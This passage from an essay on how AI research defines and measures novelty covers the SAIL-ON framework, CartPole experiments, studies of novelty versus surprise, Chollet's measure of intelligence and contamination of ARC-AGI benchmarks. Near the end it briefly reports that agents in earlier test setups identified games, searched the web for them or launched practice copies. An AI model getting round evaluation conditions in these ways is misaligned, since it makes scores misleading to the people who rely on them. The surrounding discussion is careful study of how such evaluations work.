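But the second answer depends on a modeling choice. In the published paper, the world state includes the settings of the sensor hardware. A broken camera therefore changes *w*, and the third crate counts as faux only because our *D*<sub>w</sub> ignores the camera. If *D*<sub>w</sub> included the camera's condition, the fault could be a real world novelty, which seems reasonable for a robot that has to learn to work with a damaged camera. In the preprint, the perceptual operator itself can change over time, which keeps the fault out of the world state.

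Faux novelty can also occur without a fault. If somebody wipes parcel carrier A's memory, A may report the three-unit price as new even though the price is in A's record and A's gauge has shown it before. The framework classes this report as faux, but under a definition based on knowledge, A has found a real novelty.

An agent can be right by luck. A robot that labels one crate in ten "unknown" at random may happen to flag the 9 kg crate. That crate is still an imperceptible novelty, because the robot's camera measured nothing that could distinguish it from the others.

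### Managed and nuisance novelty

These labels don't show whether a novelty matters, so Boult and colleagues also use regret, which is how much worse an action turned out than the best action available. They measure it separately in the world and in the agent's observations, because the best action given the full world state may differ from the best action given only the sensor data. They also define an agent regret, which can be higher than the observation regret if the agent makes poor use of its data.

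Suppose the robot loses 10 points for dropping a crate. It grips the 9 kg crate as if it weighed 5 kg and drops it. A stronger grip would have held it, so the world regret is 10. But a stronger grip would crush an ordinary dark crate, so anyone who knew only the shade and the previous crates would have chosen the same grip as the robot. The observation regret is therefore 0.

Boult and colleagues call a novelty a nuisance when world regret and observation regret disagree significantly, as they do here. The nearly black crate, by contrast, is a managed novelty. It weighs 5 kg, the robot's firm grip works, and there is hardly any regret.

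In handwriting recognition, Prijatelj and colleagues count a switch to another language as managed if the agent already knows its characters, because the agent can still transcribe it letter by letter. Their example of a nuisance is a stain or tear that an agent keeps mistaking for a character.

Goel and colleagues used "nuisance" differently, for a novelty that doesn't help the agent find a shorter plan. Here, the heavy crate is a nuisance because the two ways of assigning blame give different answers, though it may be important to the crate's owner.

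Three kinds of novelty and two kinds of regret, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. Boult and colleagues label all of them in a table, but some labels don't match the definitions they give. For instance, they define managed novelty as a kind of world novelty, yet the table includes "managed faux" novelties, which by definition aren't world novelties. Prijatelj and colleagues avoid the conflict by calling *any* novelty managed if it has little effect on performance.

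Boult and colleagues say that evaluations need to avoid these subtypes or account for them in the scoring. Otherwise, a robot could lose points for the heavy crate mostly because it has no scales to weigh it.

### Measuring dissimilarity in CartPole

The crate example used a simple distance with arbitrary weights. Boult and colleagues wanted a better measure for CartPole, the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers would depend on the units, so a change in pole length would count as a hundred times larger in centimeters than in meters. It would also treat every variable as equally important, regardless of how much each one affects the pole.

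Their solution compares predictions. It takes an agent that acts optimally in the old world *w*, runs it in the new world *w*′, and does the following at each moment:

1. Record the four numbers that the agent observes in the new world, *x*′.
2. Put the same four numbers into a copy of the old world, leaving its hidden values, such as gravity, as they were.
3. Apply the agent's chosen push, *a*\*, in both worlds and let each move forward by one time step.
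4. Compare the four numbers that result, and square the difference.

The dissimilarity is the average over all these moments and over different starting positions:

*D*<sub>o</sub>(*w*, *w*′) = E[(*P*(*T*(*M*(*w*, *x*′), *a*\*)) − *P*(*T*(*M*(*w*′, *x*′), *a*\*)))²]

*M* inserts the observed numbers into a world, *T* moves the world forward by one step, and E is the average. The result is roughly how badly an expert on the old world would predict the new one. The version for world dissimilarity leaves out *P*, so it also compares the things the agent can't observe.

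Under this measure, a change in gravity is an observation novelty even though gravity isn't among the four numbers the agent receives, because the pole falls differently and the measure compares how the readings develop over time. If it compared single readings, as our *D*<sub>o</sub> did with the crates, every reading under the new gravity might closely match an old one. The choice of dissimilarity function can therefore determine which subtype a change belongs to.

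The measure also gives zero for any two states of the same world, as Boult and colleagues intended. But an agent that has only seen a nearly upright pole then faces no novelty when the pole first tips to 11 degrees. In practice, the measure compares whole environments, much as Molineaux and colleagues do, although the record still determines which environments are old for the agent.

### Why gravity didn't matter and a sideways force did

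For the experiment, Boult and colleagues used an agent that looks one step ahead. It simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks the one that brings the pole closer to upright. It weights the angle at 1 and the angular velocity at 0.005, and ignores the cart's position. The agent is non-adaptive, so it keeps simulating the old world after the world changes.

They measured dissimilarity for changes in the strength of the agent's push and for a constant horizontal force on the cart, averaging over 20 starting states. In both cases, the dissimilarity grew and the agent's predictions got worse as the true value moved away from the value the agent assumed.

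As with gravity, reasonable changes in pole length or push strength did not hurt performance, which surprised the researchers. Performance collapsed only at the extremes, when the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately knocked the pole past the 12-degree limit.

When a horizontal force acted on the cart, the agent did worse the further that force was from the value the agent assumed. Boult and colleagues explain that the force directly affects which action is best. If the force is already pushing the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left.

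The difference is probably due to symmetry. The agent only needs to know which of two pushes is better, not how fast the pole will fall. Wrong values for gravity or pole length distort both of its simulations, but left and right remain mirror images, so the better push usually stays the same. A horizontal force breaks this symmetry. With a constant force of 6 to the right, the agent's pushes of 10 in either direction become 16 to the right and 4 to the left, but it still chooses as if both were 10.

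Boult and colleagues class the change in push strength as both a world novelty and an observation novelty. It is unanimous if the agent detects it and ignored if the agent doesn't, and it is managed in either case. To get an imperceptible novelty, they have to imagine a second cart and pole that the agent can't observe and that never affect the first.

They propose using regret to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. If an agent that was optimal in the old world has zero regret in the new one, they say, the novelty doesn't affect performance and the agent can ignore it. This goes slightly too far, because zero regret means only that the agent couldn't have done better, and the change may still have hurt its performance. When the horizontal force is stronger than 10, for example, no push can counteract it and the pole is bound to fall. The agent does terribly, but its regret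 is zero at any point where the best available action would fail too.

The experiment is small, and CartPole is a very simple test problem. It does show that prediction error and performance don't always change together, which matters to anyone who wants to infer one from the other. However, it barely tests the thresholds. Boult and colleagues call these changes novelties because the dissimilarities are greater than zero, so a change in gravity from 9.8 to 9.8001 would presumably count too. A threshold of zero works in a deterministic simulation. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to a three-dimensional CartPole with other moving agents, where a detector has to distinguish novelty from ordinary variation in the world.

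### The argument from error

The subtypes also suggest that novelty depends on something other than the agent's judgment. The robot is wrong when it labels the medium-pale crate "pale" and treats it as familiar, and it is wrong when the faulty camera leads it to call a familiar crate "unknown". If being novel just meant being judged novel by the agent, the robot could not make either mistake.

Agents make both mistakes. Goel and colleagues' image detector raised many false alarms. The 2019 survey by Boult and colleagues is mostly about the opposite error, missing novelty. It explains why the old method of rejecting inputs that a system is unsure about isn't enough: the system can be confident about unknown inputs.

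The argument refutes the view that an agent's reaction determines whether something is novel, which would also make it impossible for an agent with an empty *N* ever to face a novelty. It doesn't show that the standard has to be the world or a record of the agent's past. Defining novelty by what an agent can derive also explains the errors, because an agent may fail to notice that it already has the information it needs. In Nanay's account of creativity, too, an idea can seem new to a person who forgot it. All of these definitions allow an agent to be mistaken about novelty, but they differ on what the mistake is about.

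The argument also makes the term "agent novelty" awkward. If agent novelty were a kind of novelty in the full sense, the robot's "unknown" label would make the old crate novel, but in the framework that case is faux. It would be clearer to say the robot *reported* a novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues come close to this in their handwriting work, where "novelty" on its own usually means world novelty, which is what the agent should focus on detecting.

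### Who could be the oracle?

Boult and colleagues say that only an oracle with access to both the experience record and the world dissimilarity function can determine that a world state is truly novel. The agent lacks both, because it sees the world only through its sensors and rarely stores everything it receives. It also lacks the true observation dissimilarity, from which it could build its recognition function. In practice, it tries to learn such a function from data, or its programmers approximate one with fixed rules.

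The record is the easier half to obtain. In a simulation, evaluators can log every state. Outside one, a full record would include everything relevant that the agent's sensors missed, and usually nobody has that. Sometimes a person with better instruments can fill in part of it. Prijatelj and colleagues note that a camera can't capture the microscopic composition of a page or where the document came from, but a human examiner may be able to find out.

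The dissimilarity function is harder to settle, because it isn't clear that there is a correct one to find. We chose to count a kilogram ten times as much as one step of shade. With a factor of 1, the heavy crate would score 4 and not be novel. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the task and on what users require, and they write of "theories" in the plural because every choice of functions and thresholds gives a different theory of novelty. In a 2024 book from SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, Boult and colleagues present separate dissimilarity and regret functions for CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly.

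The CartPole measure relies on a physical fact, how a change in gravity affects a falling pole, instead of on arbitrary weights, so the task arguably limits the choice. But the result still depends on a reference agent. Where an optimal agent isn't available, Boult and colleagues allow the oracle to use an arbitrary one, but they caution that the dissimilarity will then depend on which one it is. Two careful evaluators with different reference agents could therefore disagree about how novel the same change is without either making an error.

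In handwriting recognition, the oracle is mostly a set of labels. A page counts as a novel writer's if its label names a writer who isn't in the training data. If that writer's hand looks almost exactly like a familiar one, the page still counts as a world novelty because of its label, but the agent will have trouble noticing. Prijatelj and colleagues warn that labels may be incomplete or missing, and that the frequencies in a dataset may not match those in the world. Evaluators then have to fill in the missing information from their own knowledge of the field.

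Labels can also be too narrow. Boult and colleagues predict that novelty will be harder to handle when a dataset gives only one label to an image that could have many, particularly if that label refers to something small. If a photograph of a busy street is labeled only "pigeon", an oracle that relies on the label will classify it as novel to a system that has received many pictures of streets but none of pigeons.

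The most serious difficulty is that the oracle misses changes in anything the world state leaves out. Boult and colleagues advise caution in deciding beforehand what matters to a task, because novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways. Suppose a crate of shade 60 and weight 5 arrives at a temperature of 200 °C and melts the robot's gripper. Our world state has no entry for temperature, so the crate's dissimilarity from the familiar dark crates is zero and the oracle would detect nothing new.

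An evaluator could add temperature to the list afterwards, recalculate and get the right answer for this crate, but would have learned that temperature mattered from the melted gripper, not from the dissimilarity function. The oracle is whoever holds the log and chose the functions, which in SAIL-ON was the evaluation team. It is not all-knowing, and Boult and colleagues acknowledge that in many real problems the world may change outside the oracle's assumptions too.

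## Cases on which the definitions disagree

On the night when a step onto a red square goes from using one unit of fuel to using three, parcel carrier B faces a novelty under every definition so far. The rule has changed, and B has never met the new one and couldn't have worked it out. B also wrongly assumes that the step will use one unit, and it notices when its gauge drops by three. The definitions only come apart in odder cases. There are five to compare:

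- Environment: today's environment differs from a chosen original in its rules, contents or observations.
- Experience: the state is sufficiently unlike every state the agent has met.
- Knowledge: the agent can't derive the fact from what it has stored.
- Verdict: the agent itself treats the input as new.
- Assumption: the situation violates an assumption in the agent's model.

Whether an agent judges something novel depends on how its designers built it. Goel and colleagues' agent makes predictions, and when one fails, it concludes that its knowledge may be incomplete. If the parcel carriers work the same way, the answers to "is it novel?" are as follows.

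| Case | Environment | Experience | Knowledge | Verdict | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met and forgotten: A trained under the new fuel rule, but someone wiped its memory | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Read about but never met: B learns the new rule from a notice | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| No sensor registers it: C has no fuel gauge | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Sensor fault: the old rule still holds, but B's gauge now drops by three on red squares | depends | no | yes | yes | yes |
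| Return to earlier conditions: the old rule comes back after B has adjusted to the new one | depends | no | yes | yes | yes |
| New arrangement: the nightly shuffle of red and grey squares produces a layout that has never come up before | no | depends | yes | no | no |
| Familiar event that breaks an assumption: B expects an open gate and finds it closed, as it has a few times before | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

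The knowledge column uses Goel and colleagues' formula, not their verbal definition, under which nothing the agent has experienced is novel. The verbal definition would change the answer to "no" in three of the seven cases: the forgotten rule, the restored rule and the closed gate.

B's notice removes the novelty under the knowledge definition. Goel and colleagues say that nothing is novel for an agent that knows everything about its environment, even if its designers supplied that knowledge in advance. The notice doesn't remove the novelty under the experience definition, because B's record shows that it has read about three-unit squares but not that it has encountered one. If B detected novelty by comparing each gauge reading with earlier ones, it would also report the first drop of three as novel, even though it had predicted it.

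C can't represent fuel, so the new rule isn't a novelty for C under the knowledge formula, and only an outsider could say that C assumed anything about fuel.

Under the environment definition, whether the faulty gauge is a novelty depends on the kind of fault. A lasting fault counts for Dannenhauer and colleagues because it changes what B observes, but an occasional error that was always possible doesn't, because the probabilities haven't changed. Under the experience definition, the faulty reading is a faux novelty, like the old crate under the faulty camera, because B has often been on one-unit squares. Under the knowledge definition, the fact B couldn't derive is that the gauge would show three units, not that the step used three units, which is false.

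When the old fuel rule returns, the environment is novel compared with last week's but not with the one the simulation started with. B may well remember the old rule, but it can't derive that the rule holds again tonight, so the knowledge column has a "yes".

The shuffled layout is not an environmental novelty, because the shuffling procedure has not changed. It may well be new to B's experience if the measure of difference counts how many squares have changed color, but not if the measure gives zero for any two states of the same world, as the CartPole measure does. B can't derive the layout in advance, so it is novel under the knowledge definition, though Goel and colleagues themselves call new arrangements of trees useless novelties. The layout breaks no assumption, because B never counted on a particular one.

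### Novelty and surprise

Most people would call the closed gate surprising, but not new. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that researchers use the two words more or less interchangeably. They call something novel when it isn't similar enough to anything in memory, and surprising when it differs from what the observer expected. Drivers who think they have just unlocked their car are surprised to find the door locked, although they have seen many locked car doors before.

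One example comes from the comic pieces that Peter Schickele wrote under the name P.D.Q. Bach. In one of them, he quotes a well-known theme from a Beethoven symphony but gives it a banal ending, and listeners burst out laughing. People who know the symphony expect Beethoven's own continuation, even though it is extremely rare in Western music, with a probability below 0.007, so they are surprised when Schickele replaces it with a common one.

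An improbable event can be familiar, which is a problem for the common practice in machine learning of treating improbable inputs as novel. Barto and colleagues point out that an event that happened only once may seem very unlikely to happen again, yet be so memorable that a person would recognize it immediately. Liu and colleagues agree that something an agent has seen before isn't novel, however unlikely it is in its context. Neuroscientists have sometimes blurred this distinction too. In some experiments, participants hear a series of identical tones occasionally interrupted by an odd sound, such as a cow's moo. Part of the brain's response is known as the "novelty P3", although the participants have presumably all heard a cow before.

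Something can be novel without being surprising. Barto and colleagues think surprise may always accompany novelty, at least if an agent is constantly predicting what comes next, because an agent can't predict a thing it has no representation of and so must have been predicting something else. But an agent can also expect something new without expecting anything in particular. B expects each night's layout to be one it hasn't met, and it is usually right. Every frame of white noise on a television is almost certainly a pattern of dots the viewer has never seen, but after a few seconds none of the frames is surprising. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the example of a fridge being taken away for repair. If you know that someone is coming to take it, the kitchen without a fridge is novel when you get home, but it doesn't surprise you.

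The agent has read about the fridge but never encountered one, and the closed gate is the reverse. Judged by these two cases, "violated assumption" is closer to a definition of surprise than of novelty.

Xu and colleagues tested whether novelty and surprise affect people's behavior in different ways. Their 12 participants clicked through a maze of images. Each screen showed one image and four grey disks, and clicking a disk led to another image. The task was to find a goal image ten times. Of the other ten images, seven formed a path to the goal and three were traps, whose disks mostly led back to the traps. Participants got no feedback on their progress. After each participant had found the goal five times, the researchers swapped two images on the path without telling them.

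Random clicking would take about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. Participants needed 118 on average the first time, and fewer than 20 in each of the next four rounds. In the round after the swap they needed 68.

The researchers defined the novelty of an image *s* by how rarely it had appeared:

*N*(*s*) = −log [(*C*(*s*) + 1) / (*t* + 11)]

*C*(*s*) is the number of times the participant has reached the image, *t* is the total across all images, and 11 is the number of different images. After 89 steps, a trap that has come up 39 times has a novelty of −log(40/100), or about 0.9 with natural logarithms. An image that has not come up yet has a novelty of −log(1/100), or about 4.6. Surprise depends instead on how unlikely the next image was, given the current image and the chosen disk. Familiar images were therefore very surprising after the swap, because they turned up in the wrong places.

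Xu and colleagues then compared 13 models of how participants chose their clicks, including random clicking. The best model treats novelty as a reward and uses surprise to set the learning rate. In the first round, it predicted 51% of clicks, compared with 25% for chance and 46% for the best model based on seeking uncertainty. After the swap, models with a fixed learning rate did worse. In the best model, the learning rate after a very surprising step was more than eight times the rate after an expected one. Brain recordings from ten of the participants also fitted the distinction, since activity began to track novelty about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and surprise at about 300.

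So people do seem to respond differently to the two, but this isn't quite the distinction that Barto and colleagues drew. The participants had seen all the images before they started, so none was completely new to them. The formula measures rarity, and Xu and colleagues accept "rareness" as another name for it. Oddly, an image becomes more novel under this formula each time the participant clicks somewhere else. The maze also rewarded novelty-seeking, because the least visited images were near the goal.

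*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, dealt with that last problem. It analyzed 57 participants in a larger maze, where 50 of the 58 ordinary images belonged to a region with mostly random connections. Someone who wanted information would eventually lose interest in this region, because there is little to learn about it beyond its randomness, while someone who wanted novelty would keep being drawn in. The maze had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each participant could reach only one.

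Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs kept exploring the random region in later rounds, with no sign of slowing down. Even some who had found the 4-franc goal spent time there, though they had nothing better to find. Novelty-seeking again explained people's choices better than seeking information or surprise did. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their model, which has about 30 parameters, more as a summary of behavior than as an account of what goes on in people's heads. They didn't change the maze partway through, so the study supports the earlier finding about novelty and exploration but doesn't retest the one about surprise and learning.

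### Is "novel" an incomplete predicate?

Two people on opposite sides of a town square can correctly give opposite answers about whether the church is to the left of the town hall, because "to the left of" is incomplete without a viewpoint. Perhaps "novel" is incomplete in the same way, and a claim that something is novel is true or false only once someone specifies a comparison set and a measure of difference.

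The definition of world novelty by Boult and colleagues already has the right form. For a comparison set *S*, a measure of difference *D* and a threshold δ, we can say that *x* is novel relative to *S* when

min *D*(*s*, *x*) > δ,

where the minimum runs over every *s* in *S*. If *S* is the agent's record, this is the experience definition. If *S* contains only the original environment, and *D* is 1 for any difference in rules or observations and 0 otherwise, it is the environment definition with a threshold of zero. For the knowledge definition, *S* contains everything the agent can derive, and for the assumption definition it contains every situation that the agent's assumptions allow. Both can use the same all-or-nothing measure.

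The agent's own verdict doesn't fit as well, because agents can be wrong about novelty. It makes more sense to treat the verdict as the agent's attempt to say whether something is novel, and that attempt can be right or wrong once someone has specified what the thing is being compared with.

If this proposal is right, much of the disagreement disappears. The mass spectrometer is new relative to what the patient knows and old relative to what the doctor knows, and neither is mistaken. Molineaux and colleagues can call the forgotten fuel rule novel because the simulation has changed, while an evaluator with A's training log can call it old. Both are correct because they are answering different questions. Boult and colleagues come close to saying this when they write of "theories" of novelty, in the plural.

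The proposal also shows that something can be relative without being subjective. From the fountain, the church is to the left of the town hall, and someone standing there who thinks otherwise is wrong. Likewise, the three-unit rule is in A's record, whatever A believes about it.

Filling in *S* and *D* doesn't settle disputes about what *x* is. People can agree on a comparison set and still disagree about whether B's gauge is part of the environment, or what language to describe C's situation in.

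The comparison with "to the left of" also has a limit. Nobody needs to argue about which side of the square to stand on, but people usually call something novel for a reason, and some comparison sets suit that reason better than others. A doctor tracing a child's allergic reaction wants to know which foods are new to the child's diet, and what the child remembers eating matters little. A parent planning a birthday treat cares more about the child's memory. The maze experiments suggest that one person can even use two comparisons at once, with rarity guiding where to explore and expectations guiding how fast to learn.

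Knowing the purpose doesn't always settle which definition to use. Suppose an engineer wants to test whether an agent can learn the new fuel rule from scratch, but doesn't know whether the wipe removed every trace of A's training. If it did, A is as good a test subject as B, and what matters is what A knows now. If it didn't, A may have a head start that doesn't show up in anything it can currently derive, and the record of its training would be the safer guide.

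### Does similarity depend on an observer?

A harder problem is deciding how different two stimuli must be to count as distinct. *Representational similarity modulates neural and behavioral signatures of novelty* (Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner, 2026) illustrates this with striped patterns. If an animal sees stripes at 45 degrees and then at 60 degrees, a model that counts how often each pattern has appeared must treat the second pattern as either a repeat or a new one. The second pattern is entirely new if patterns count as different when they are more than 10 degrees apart, but as familiar as an exact repeat if the threshold is 20 degrees. Both thresholds are realistic for mice.

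Becker and colleagues replace the threshold with overlapping features, so that seeing one pattern also makes similar patterns somewhat familiar. In their model, stripes at 60 degrees are therefore less novel than stripes at 85 degrees. They applied the model to two existing mouse datasets, one on brain responses to new images and one on exploration of an unfamiliar place, and found that similarity affected novelty in both.

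This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but somebody still has to choose the features. Becker and colleagues modeled the image features on cells in the mouse's visual cortex. This makes sense for explaining how mice respond, but it makes the result relative to mice. The two patterns differ by 15 degrees regardless of who sees them, but how much that difference matters depends on the animal.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a choice like this is unavoidable. Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the properties they share, and allow any collection of things to define a property. Among five crates, every pair shares exactly eight properties, because eight of the possible collections include both crates. In general, any two of *n* things share 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> such properties. All pairs are then equally similar, so no crate could be more novel than another. To get a different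 result, we have to count only some properties or give them different weights. Goodman's example was luggage at an airport, where a pilot cares about the weight of the bags and a passenger cares about who owns them.

Once we have decided to compare crates by weight, a 5 kg crate is more like a 6 kg crate than a 9 kg one, no matter who is looking, so similarity isn't all in the mind. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain respects of similarity are genuine and others are artificial. They say blue is really more similar to purple than to yellow, even though one can invent endless respects in which it isn't. Mass is a safer example than color, because things with the same mass respond alike to a given force whether or not anyone is interested in them, while how colors resemble each other probably depends on the eyes that see them.

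Even so, a list of genuine respects wouldn't be enough to measure novelty, because most situations differ in several respects at once. We would also need to know how many kilograms of extra weight are equivalent to a given change in temperature. A task can determine this, as it did in CartPole, but only relative to that task and a reference agent. Whether any overall weighting is correct independently of tasks and agents is an open question in metaphysics, and experiments on agents or mice are unlikely to settle it.

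Defining novelty as any difference between two environments can partly avoid this problem, because two sets of rules are either identical or not. But then even the most trivial difference counts. The relevance filter of Dannenhauer and colleagues excludes some of these differences, but somebody has to decide what the agent's score measures.

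## Unforeseen by the designer as well as the agent

The definitions compared so far leave out the person who built the agent. Suppose parcel carrier B's designer hears a rumor that the fuel rule might change, so she adds a line of code that makes B avoid any color of square on which its gauge drops by three. The rule then changes, and B steps on one red square and routes around the rest. B had never met a three-unit square, so the rule was new to its experience, and the environment had also changed. But B's success is mostly evidence that its designer was well informed. We learn little from it about how B would cope with a change she hadn't thought of.

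An agent's past is therefore the wrong comparison set for many tests. To learn what an agent can do without help, evaluators also have to ask what its designer expected.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, distinguished two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is handling situations that the system hasn't met. Developer-aware generalization is handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, which in effect counts the developer as part of the system.

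Chollet worried that developers can use enough built-in knowledge or training data to make a system good at almost any fixed task without making it any better at learning. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts with), its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks.

The formal version uses the same *K*, *s* and *p* as Alspector's formula, where *K* is program length, *s* is the shortest adequate program for the task, and *p* is the shortest optimal program for the training situations. It also adds *a*, the agent before any training.

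- Generalization difficulty is *K*(*s* | *p*, *a*) / *K*(*s*). It is the share of the solution that neither the training situations nor the agent's initial state supplies. Without *a*, it is the ratio that Alspector uses.
- Priors are (*K*(*s*) − *K*(*s* | *a*)) / *K*(*s*), the share of the solution that the agent's initial state supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information the agent receives during training, not counting anything it already had, again as a share of *K*(*s*).

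Leaving out some weights, an agent's credit for a task is

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over tasks and over possible courses of training.

Suppose the shortest good program for the parcel world under the new rule takes 1,000 bits, and training under the old rule supplies all but 100 of them. The generalization difficulty is then 0.1. If the designer's extra line supplies the missing 100 bits, the difficulty drops to zero, and B gets no credit for the task however well it performs.

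B's designer could instead have given it a general routine for re-estimating how much fuel each color uses. She would have built that in too, but it contains less information about this particular change, so B would keep more of the credit. The difference between equipping an agent to learn and telling it the answer is a matter of degree. Because *K* is uncomputable, evaluators can't calculate that degree from the formula, so they have to limit what designers know by other means.

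### A barrier between evaluators and designers

SAIL-ON kept its evaluation teams separate from the teams that built the agents, so the builders couldn't write a response to a particular change in advance. Testing in several domains also made special preparation harder. Someone who knows Monopoly well could list most of the rules an evaluator might change and prepare for each, but the list would be useless in Angry Birds.

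The barrier seems to matter. Goel and colleagues' image detector was less reliable on novelties that an outside team had kept hidden from them than on those they had used to tune it, although the hidden ones may also have been harder to detect.

The barrier can't hide everything from designers. If they know SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty, they can prepare for a new object or a changed action without knowing which one is coming, and they learn a little more about the test from every round of scores.

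Secrecy also makes the results hard for reviewers to verify. They can't examine the novelties that an agent supposedly handled, so they have to take the evaluators' word that the changes were hard and that nobody leaked them. If the evaluators publish the novelties so that reviewers can check them, the next team can train on them.

### What has a language model experienced?

Keeping a test secret is enough only if evaluators know what the agent has already encountered. For a small agent in a simulation, they can check a log. But companies train large language models on text from much of the public internet and on other material they usually don't list, so outsiders lack the record needed to judge world novelty.

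It is also unclear who counts as the developer. If the knowledge that went into a system includes the writings of millions of people, "new to the developer" comes close to meaning "absent from the public record". Chess players use that standard for a novel move.

Chollet's own benchmark had this problem. He released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Both used private puzzles for official scoring, so a model couldn't score well just by memorizing published answers.

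That protection was weaker than it looked. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors that the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colors, so the model had presumably learned the color scheme in training.

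This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to the format, but not that it had seen any private puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped. However, exposure to the format may be enough. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The model may still never have seen a given private puzzle, but that puzzle will closely resemble ones it has practiced on. Whether the puzzle counts as new then depends on how much it must differ from the practice puzzles.

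### Games that are deliberately unlike the published ones

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed its next benchmark with this in mind. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player gets at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. The games come in three sets:

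- Anyone can play the 25 public games. They are easier than the rest, and their purpose is to show what the benchmark is like.
- The Foundation uses the 55 semi-private games to test companies' models. The models run on the companies' own servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak.
- The 55 fully private games are for the Foundation's yearly competition, and only a few partners ever receive them.

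ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and developers used the public ones for training. ARC-AGI-3 has far more private games than public ones, and the private games are "intentionally out-of-distribution". They use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public games, so practicing on imitations of the public games should help less.

The Foundation also required each game to be new compared with existing video games and with the games it had already made. As a practical check, it asked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions were 100 lines each, a single program of 100 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. This is a dissimilarity function with a threshold, much like those of Boult and colleagues, but it compares games with one another without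 considering any agent's past. The paper describes the check only for the Foundation's own games, so the claim that they differ from existing video games seems to rest on the designers' judgment.

The designers meant the games' ingredients to be familiar, so they used objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics and characters that pursue goals, which people understand without special training. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The novelty is supposed to come from how the rules combine.

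### Scoring against people who are new to the game

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Each person got one attempt at a game they had never seen. For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

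(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap for levels on which the agent needs fewer actions than the baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

In a hypothetical game with three levels, the human baselines are 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent finishes level 1 in 20 actions and level 2 in 25, then gets stuck on level 3.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
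|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | unfinished | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The weights add up to 6, so the agent's score for the game is 1.53 / 6, or 25.5%. If it had finished level 3 in exactly 30 actions, it would have scored 75.5%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Squaring penalizes trial and error. An agent that takes five times as many actions as the baseline gets only 4% for that level, and the Foundation's official tests stop it at that point. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

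Prior exposure directly affects this score because someone who already knows the rules can skip exploring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats the difference between an expert's action count and that of the best first attempt as the number of actions it takes to learn the game. The comparison with people is fair only if the game is as new to the agent as it was to them.

The score also leaves out most of what Chollet put in the denominator of his definition. It counts experience within the game, but not the practice an agent had beforehand or the knowledge its designers built in. Two agents could get the same score even if one had trained on a million similar games and the other on none.

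### Near-perfect scores on the public games

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. By July, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 98.97% and 98.77% on the public games at two settings of reasoning effort (Rodionov, 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*). The agent writes its hypothesis about a game's rules as a program and can replay its recorded moves to check whether the program reproduces what happened. In both runs it completed all 183 levels with less than half of the human baseline's total actions.

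OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the public games came out, so the games might have been in its training data. Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and the games' real identifiers from everything the agent could see, and he blocked web search. His earlier setups had let agents recover a game's identity, search the web for it, or start a second copy to practice in. But a model might still recognize a game from how it looks, and Rodionov concludes that he can't rule out prior exposure. He claims only that the agent has saturated the public set.

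Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, storage and tools. The model scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in one that made it write and test programs, as Rodionov's agent did. The model had memorized the same material in both cases, so memorization alone can't explain the difference. It could still have contributed, since a better harness might also help a model use what it has memorized.

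The obvious way to check for prior exposure is to compare a model's scores on published and unpublished games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private games are harder by design, so the gap may not reflect prior exposure. The Foundation made the private games different from the public ones, which protected the private games against overfitting but made this comparison almost useless for detecting it.

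### Scores on the held-out games

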